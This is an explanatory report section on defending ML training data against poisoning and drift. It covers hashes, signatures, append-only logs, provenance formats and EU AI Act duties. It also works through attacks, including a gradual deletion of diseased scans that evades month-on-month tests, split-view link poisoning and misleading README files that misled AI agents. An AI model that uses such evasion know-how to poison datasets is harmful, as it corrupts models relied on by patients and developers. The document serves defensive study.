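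### Gradual drift and sudden attacks

Once a test has found a change, the developer still has to decide whether someone caused it deliberately. In their 2025 guidance, the NSA and its partners suggest looking at how quickly the change happened. They consider gradual changes more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic ones more likely to be an attack, because attackers often want to affect a model quickly.

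An attacker who skews the data gradually can easily evade a test that compares each month with the last. Suppose Clinic B normally sends 500 scans a month, 100 of them diseased. An employee deletes five diseased scans in the first month, ten in the second and so on, reaching 50 in the tenth. The clinic's disease rate falls from 20% to 11.1%, but by only 0.8 to 1 percentage point each month. The difference between two months' rates has a standard error of more than 2 points, so the test would almost certainly not reveal the attack.

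Comparing each month with the original 20% works much better. The rate is about 2.3 standard errors too low by the fifth month and 4.7 by the tenth. The developer therefore needs to keep a fixed reference, even after updating the model. The agencies recommend retraining regularly on current data to deal with drift. If the developer decides a gradual change must be drift and follows this advice, the new model will learn from the depleted data.

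The rule also fails in the other direction, because data can change abruptly without an attacker. The agencies' own examples of drift include a switch from miles to kilometres and a company merger, either of which could change the data overnight. In *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, a drift test detected a sudden change to X-rays from a different manufacturer's equipment, with a p-value below 0.001. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* describes a monitor that detects a switch from one public X-ray collection to another, or from adults to children.

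A clinic that replaced its scanner or a developer who added a new supplier would trigger the same kind of alarm, so the speed of a change is weak evidence of intent. But an abrupt change is easier to investigate, because the developer can use its date to decide which deliveries, software updates and provenance records to check first.

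## Checking metadata and provenance

A statistical test can reveal that the mix of records has changed. To trace the change, a developer needs provenance, the record of where the data came from, who handled them and what was changed. Cryptography can protect this record, but it can't show whether the original entries were correct. If a doctor at Clinic B enters the wrong diagnosis, the record can still pass every later cryptographic check.

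### What a hash covers

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, the function that Carlini and colleagues suggest for image datasets, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing a single pixel produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If a scan's hash today matches the one stored at export, the scan hasn't changed since then.

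Hashes for all the images in LAION-5B, at 32 bytes each, would fill about 160 gigabytes, a tiny fraction of the space the images take up.

A hash can reveal changes only to the data it covers. If a developer hashes only the images, anyone can change a clinic tag without changing the hash. According to Carlini and colleagues, a version of LAION-5B came with hashes of each link and caption but not of the image, so the buyer of an expired domain could have replaced the image without changing the hashes.

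To cover everything, a developer can hash each scan together with its metadata, then hash the list of results:

$$h_i=H(\text{image}_i,\ \text{tag}_i,\ \text{label}_i)\qquad M=H(h_1,h_2,\dots,h_n)$$

The single value $M$ changes if anyone alters, adds, deletes or reorders a record. But a person who can edit the dataset may also be able to replace $M$, so the developer has to store it elsewhere or have someone sign it.

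| What happened to a scan | Hash stored beside each image | Signed $M$ from the time of export | Clinic's own log of scans, tags and hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone altered the image after export | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Someone changed its tag from B to A after export | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Someone deleted it after export | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| A filter removed it before export | Missed | Missed | Caught |
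| A doctor entered the wrong diagnosis | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| The clinic never scanned the patient | Missed | Missed | Missed |

### Who signed the data

A signer makes a digital signature by combining the hash with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved exactly these data. In their 2025 guidance, the NSA and its partners recommend signing the original data and having each person who revises the data sign the new version.

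If an employee with permission to revise the collection deletes 1,000 of Clinic B's scans showing disease and signs the rest, the signature is still valid. Unless somebody stole the key, the developer can use the signature to find out whom to ask about the data, but not to determine whether the deletion was sabotage or the result of a badly set filter.

The agencies also ask organisations to sign a dataset when it arrives, which protects against later tampering inside the organisation. But if the scans were already missing, the signature certifies the incomplete dataset, and the dataset would fail the check if someone later restored them.

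Supplier certification has a similar weakness. The NSA and its partners suggest that data users require a supplier to state formally that its systems are free from "known compromised data". A supplier that never checked for compromised data could honestly sign this statement, because it would not know of any.

### Logs that expose deletions

The agencies recommend keeping provenance in an append-only ledger, a log to which people can add entries but whose past entries nobody can change unnoticed. One way to build it is to include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

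$$e_t=H(e_{t-1},\ \text{entry}_t)$$

If each hash in a log covers both its entry and the previous hash, changing an entry changes its hash and every hash after it. Someone who controls the whole log could still recompute the hashes or delete the most recent entries, so an outsider should keep a copy of a recent hash.

Carlini and colleagues go further and propose public logs modelled on certificate transparency, which lets anyone see which security certificates exist for a website. If curators had to publish their links, captions and hashes this way, they couldn't secretly give one user a different dataset from everyone else's. A hash from the curator wouldn't reveal the difference, because the curator could send each user a hash matching their version.

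A developer can also detect deleted scans much sooner from a log of how many scans a clinic produced than from a statistical test, because a complete count has no sampling error. In the gradual attack on Clinic B, the clinic's disease rate took about five months to fall clearly below the original 20%. If the scanner numbered every scan and the clinic reported the monthly total, the developer would see in the first month that only 495 of 500 scans had arrived.

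Scans have to be numbered before any step that might lose them. If the export software numbers only the scans that pass the quality filter, the rejected scans will leave no gaps in the sequence. A gap may have an innocent cause, such as a test image or a patient who refused to share data. A gap also doesn't reveal the missing patient's diagnosis, so the clinic should log the monthly number of diagnoses as well.

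The NSA and its partners acknowledge that append-only storage is awkward when an organisation has to delete data. A developer could remove a scan, for example, and add an entry with its hash, the reason and the name of the person responsible. For permanent edits such as cropping or resizing, the agencies want developers to store the new version as a separate entry and document the change. They also want developers to check the database's certificate before every training run, and to abort the run and audit the whole database if the check fails.

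### Content Credentials

Content Credentials use signatures to attach metadata to a photograph, video or other media file. The metadata can state who made the file, what tools they used and how they edited it. The signature binds this information to the content, so a genuine photograph's credentials will fail the check if someone moves them to another picture.

The NSA and its partners warn that credentials alone can't establish whether content is "true". A photographer can sign a picture that has a false description. Missing credentials also prove little, since many older images never had any and people can save copies without them. A developer who kept only images with credentials could skew the sample, because whether an image has them depends partly on its maker's equipment and habits.

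### A list of links with and without hashes

Stored hashes can stop split-view poisoning, in which an attacker replaces the pictures behind a dataset's links. The download program hashes each file it receives and discards any file whose hash doesn't match the stored one, which keeps the attacker's pictures out of the training set. Without this check, the program saves whatever it finds at each address and pairs it with the listed caption.

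The curator has to compute the hashes from the images that were originally checked. Nobody saved the original files for LAION-400M, so the hashes its curators later added presumably come from a later download. Those hashes can't rule out changes made before that download.

The download program also has to check the hashes. PubFig and FaceScrub already included hashes when Carlini and colleagues examined six popular download scripts for each dataset. Only one script per dataset could check the hashes, and the one for PubFig did so only if the user ran a separate program.

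The check can also be expensive. Carlini and colleagues compared the original 2018 images in CC-3M with what the same links returned in 2023.

| CC-3M | Images | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset, 2018 | 3.3 million | 100% |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million | 88% |
| Online and identical to the original | 1.1 million | 33% |

A strict check would reject 1.8 million images, or 62% of those still online, because they have changed. Most of these changes are probably harmless, because websites routinely resize, crop and re-encode pictures or replace them with sharper versions. The researchers also searched CC-3M for attacks and found none.

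Rejecting so many images is also a form of selection. If Clinic B moves its scans to a website that automatically resizes them, all 10,000 will fail the check while Clinic A's pass, and the developer will lose a whole subgroup. A strict check also doesn't stop an attacker who returns errors for chosen images, since there is no file to compare. In both cases, the developer should count failures by clinic and label, because the overall failure rate could hide the pattern.

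A perceptual hash gives similar results for images that look alike, so it would keep more images with harmless changes. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes. But an attacker can craft an image to fool a perceptual hash, so Carlini and colleagues conclude that switching to one wouldn't meaningfully prevent their attack.

Exact hashes err the other way, by flagging harmless changes such as re-encoding. When the researchers used them in that search, they found two domains that seemed to have changed hands and that a visual comparison of the images had not flagged. Both were false alarms, because the domain records had lapsed for a time but the same owners had kept the domains and re-encoded their images.

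The simplest defence would be to distribute the images instead of links, but the cost, privacy and copyright problems that led curators to publish links usually prevent that.

### Deriving a field again from the content

Hashes don't show whether a tag was right when somebody first entered it. To check that, a developer has to compare the tag with other evidence, starting with the content itself.

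The developer could check the clinic tag with a network that recognises which hospital an X-ray came from, like the one Zech and colleagues trained. Suppose someone has retagged 1,000 of Clinic B's diseased scans as Clinic A's, so that 91,000 scans now carry tag A. A network that is right 99.9% of the time, roughly as theirs was, would flag about 999 of the false tags and 90 of the correct ones, so about 92% of the flagged tags would be false. At 98% accuracy, it would flag 980 false tags and 1,800 correct ones, so only about 35% of the flagged tags would be false. The developer should train the network on scans whose origin is certain, because it could otherwise learn the false tags.

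Other fields are harder to derive. A program can usually identify the language of a long document, but it is less reliable for short texts and closely related languages. Text can sometimes prove that a date is too early. For example, a page dated 2015 that describes the COVID-19 pandemic has either a wrong date or later edits. A date that is too late is harder to detect, because a page written in 2021 may mention nothing after 2015. Diagnoses are harder still to derive, because a developer with a program that could reliably read them from scans wouldn't need to train a new one. An existing model can still flag doubtful labels for a radiologist to review.

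If software produced a metadata field, the developer can check it by running the same software again. A different result shows that the field, the content or the software has changed. The software would repeat its own mistakes, so a matching result doesn't show that the field is correct. The developer needs a different program or a person to find those mistakes.

### Comparing fields and checking a sample by hand

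Auditors can also check two fields against each other. Suppose each scan carries the serial number of the machine that made it, and Clinic B's machine has only been used there. If someone changes only the clinic tags, 1,000 scans will appear to come from Clinic A but carry the serial number of Clinic B's machine.

Checking two metadata fields against each other works best if they come from separate sources. If each is wrong 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both will be wrong in only about one record in 10,000. But if the export software fills in both from the same table, one faulty script or one person with access can introduce errors that leave the two fields in agreement.

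The most direct check is to have experts label a random sample again without seeing the original labels. If a share $q$ of all records is false, the chance that a sample of $m$ contains at least one of them is

$$1-(1-q)^m$$

When 1% of the tags are false, as after the retagging, a sample of 300 scans has about a 95% chance of including at least one false tag. Sampling where false tags are likely reduces the number of scans needed. False tags make up a tenth of the diseased scans now tagged A, so about 30 scans from that group would give nearly the same chance.

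Sampling is much less useful against a targeted attack. The training set in the TikTok attack had five false variants among about 33,000 apps. A developer would have to check about 15,000 random apps for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The formula gives about 20,000 because it assumes that the collection is much larger than the sample.

### How honest errors hide tampering

These calculations assume that every false tag is suspicious. In practice, many fields are wrong for ordinary reasons, so tampering only adds to an existing error rate. The table shows how many records a developer would have to check for an 80% chance of noticing that someone had falsified another 1% of them. The last two rows use the sample-size formula for proportions at the 5% significance level and assume that the developer knows the normal error rate exactly.

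| Normal error rate | Error rate after tampering | Records to check |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | about 160 |
| 2% | 3% | about 1,700 |
| 30% | 31% | about 16,600 |

Audits have found very high error rates in some metadata fields. In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues traced the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets and found that, on popular hosting sites, more than 70% of licences were missing and error rates exceeded 50%. A wrongly recorded licence affects training only if a developer filters by licence, but the finding suggests that nobody had been checking the field carefully.

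Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2022), in *Quality at a Glance*, inspected 205 single-language collections from five large multilingual datasets. At least 15 contained no usable text, and in many others fewer than half the sentences were of acceptable quality. Many collections also had wrong or ambiguous language codes. The problems were worst for languages with little text online. In a collection like that, a few hundred deliberately mislabelled documents would be hard to distinguish from the existing errors.

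High rates of honest error also affect how people interpret the problems they find. In the experiment with misleading README files, the AI agents attributed most of the problems they flagged to honest error. Correcting routine mistakes therefore improves security, because later tampering stands out more when errors are rare.

### Replaying the random choices

A random seed is metadata about a training run, and a developer can check it by replaying the choices it produced. Before training, the developer records the seed, the version of the random number generator and the dataset's value $M$. A second computer then works out which records the program should have sampled and in what order. This takes little compute because the second computer only generates record numbers and doesn't train a model.

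During training, the program logs the number of each record it loads. With four-byte record numbers, each pass through 100,000 scans adds only 0.4 megabytes to the log. Any difference between the log and the expected list would expose the attacks that reorder batches or replace their contents. A malicious data loader could log the expected numbers while loading other scans, so a separate part of the training software should also hash the contents of each batch it receives.

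A successful replay shows that the seed produced the order, but not that the seed was chosen fairly. Suppose a supplier tries 1,000 seeds for splitting a collection into training and test sets and reports only the split with the best score. The replay would still match perfectly. With 10,000 test scans and 95% accuracy, scores vary by about 0.2 points from split to split, so the best of 1,000 would typically be about 0.7 points too high.

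To prevent this, the supplier can first publish $M$ and then compute the seed from $M$ and a random number that an outside organisation releases later. Nobody could then try out seeds in advance.

### Machine-readable dataset records

Automated checks need provenance that software can read. The most widely used format seems to be Croissant, from the industry group MLCommons. The *Croissant Format Specification* (MLCommons, 2026) dates version 1.1 to 29 January, and MLCommons (2026) announced it in February.

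Version 1.1 adds provenance based on PROV-O, a web standard that describes entities, activities and agents. For the two clinics, the original scans and the filtered collection would be entities, the filtering would be an activity, and the software or person that ran it would be the agent. A record can describe a whole dataset, a file or a single example. If the publisher recorded all of this, a developer could see that the scans had been filtered for quality before they entered the collection.

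MLCommons says that 700,000 datasets carry Croissant metadata. The Open Data Institute, which co-authored the new version, puts the number at over 800,000 on Hugging Face alone. Both organisations promote the format, and the counts are little guide to how many publishers document their data carefully. Slides from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference that recommended Croissant for its dataset papers in 2024, list Hugging Face and Kaggle as platforms that generate the records automatically. Software can copy a column's name and type from a file, but it usually can't work out who collected the data or which records they left out. Neither count shows how many datasets use the new provenance fields.

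PROV-O provides a vocabulary for describing a dataset's history, but no evidence that the description is true. MLCommons is therefore too generous in calling the resulting Croissant record a detailed audit trail if the publisher simply writes it. MLCommons also wants autonomous agents to use these records to find data, but a false record could mislead them in the same way agents were misled in the README experiment. A signed record would at least identify who made the claim.

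Other formats overlap with Croissant. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has published data provenance standards that cover a dataset's source, history and permitted uses. An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets and software in a system. SPDX and CycloneDX, two formats for listing software components, now have fields for models and datasets. Such a list could help a developer find every model trained on a dataset later found to be corrupt. It would show which version of the two clinics' collection went into a model, but not that the collection was missing half of Clinic B's diseased scans.

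### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act covers unrepresentative data and data poisoning in separate articles. Both articles apply to high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and credit-scoring models.

Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for their intended purpose. Developers must also look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights and take steps to prevent and correct them. A collection missing half of Clinic B's scans showing disease could breach these duties even if the loss was accidental.

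Checking for such biases may require sensitive information, such as a person's ethnicity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, extends an existing permission to use such data for these checks, when strictly necessary, to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers of other AI systems. The permission applies before the duties in Article 10 do, so that developers can prepare.

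The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers to take measures, where appropriate, to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attempts to manipulate the training data. The same paragraph begins by requiring resilience against "unauthorised third parties". An employee who withholds scans they are permitted to handle may not count as one, although the sentence on data poisoning doesn't restrict who the attacker can be.

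Article 15 also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. For example, a hospital might scan only patients a model rates as high-risk, then retrain the model on those scans.

The Act doesn't specify which checks are enough. Separate standards were supposed to give developers the technical details, but they are late, and the amending regulation cites the delay as one reason compliance has been harder than expected.

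The amendment also postponed the duties. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives two start dates: 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for those covered by the product laws in Annex I. A note from the law firm William Fry, *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (3 December 2026), gives the same dates for the high-risk duties as a whole. The first date would apply to a bank's credit model, and the second would probably apply to the two clinics' scan reader because it is a medical device.

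According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market before its start date is generally subject to the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A hospital could therefore still be using a scan reader trained on the depleted collection after August 2028, without its developer having to meet either article.
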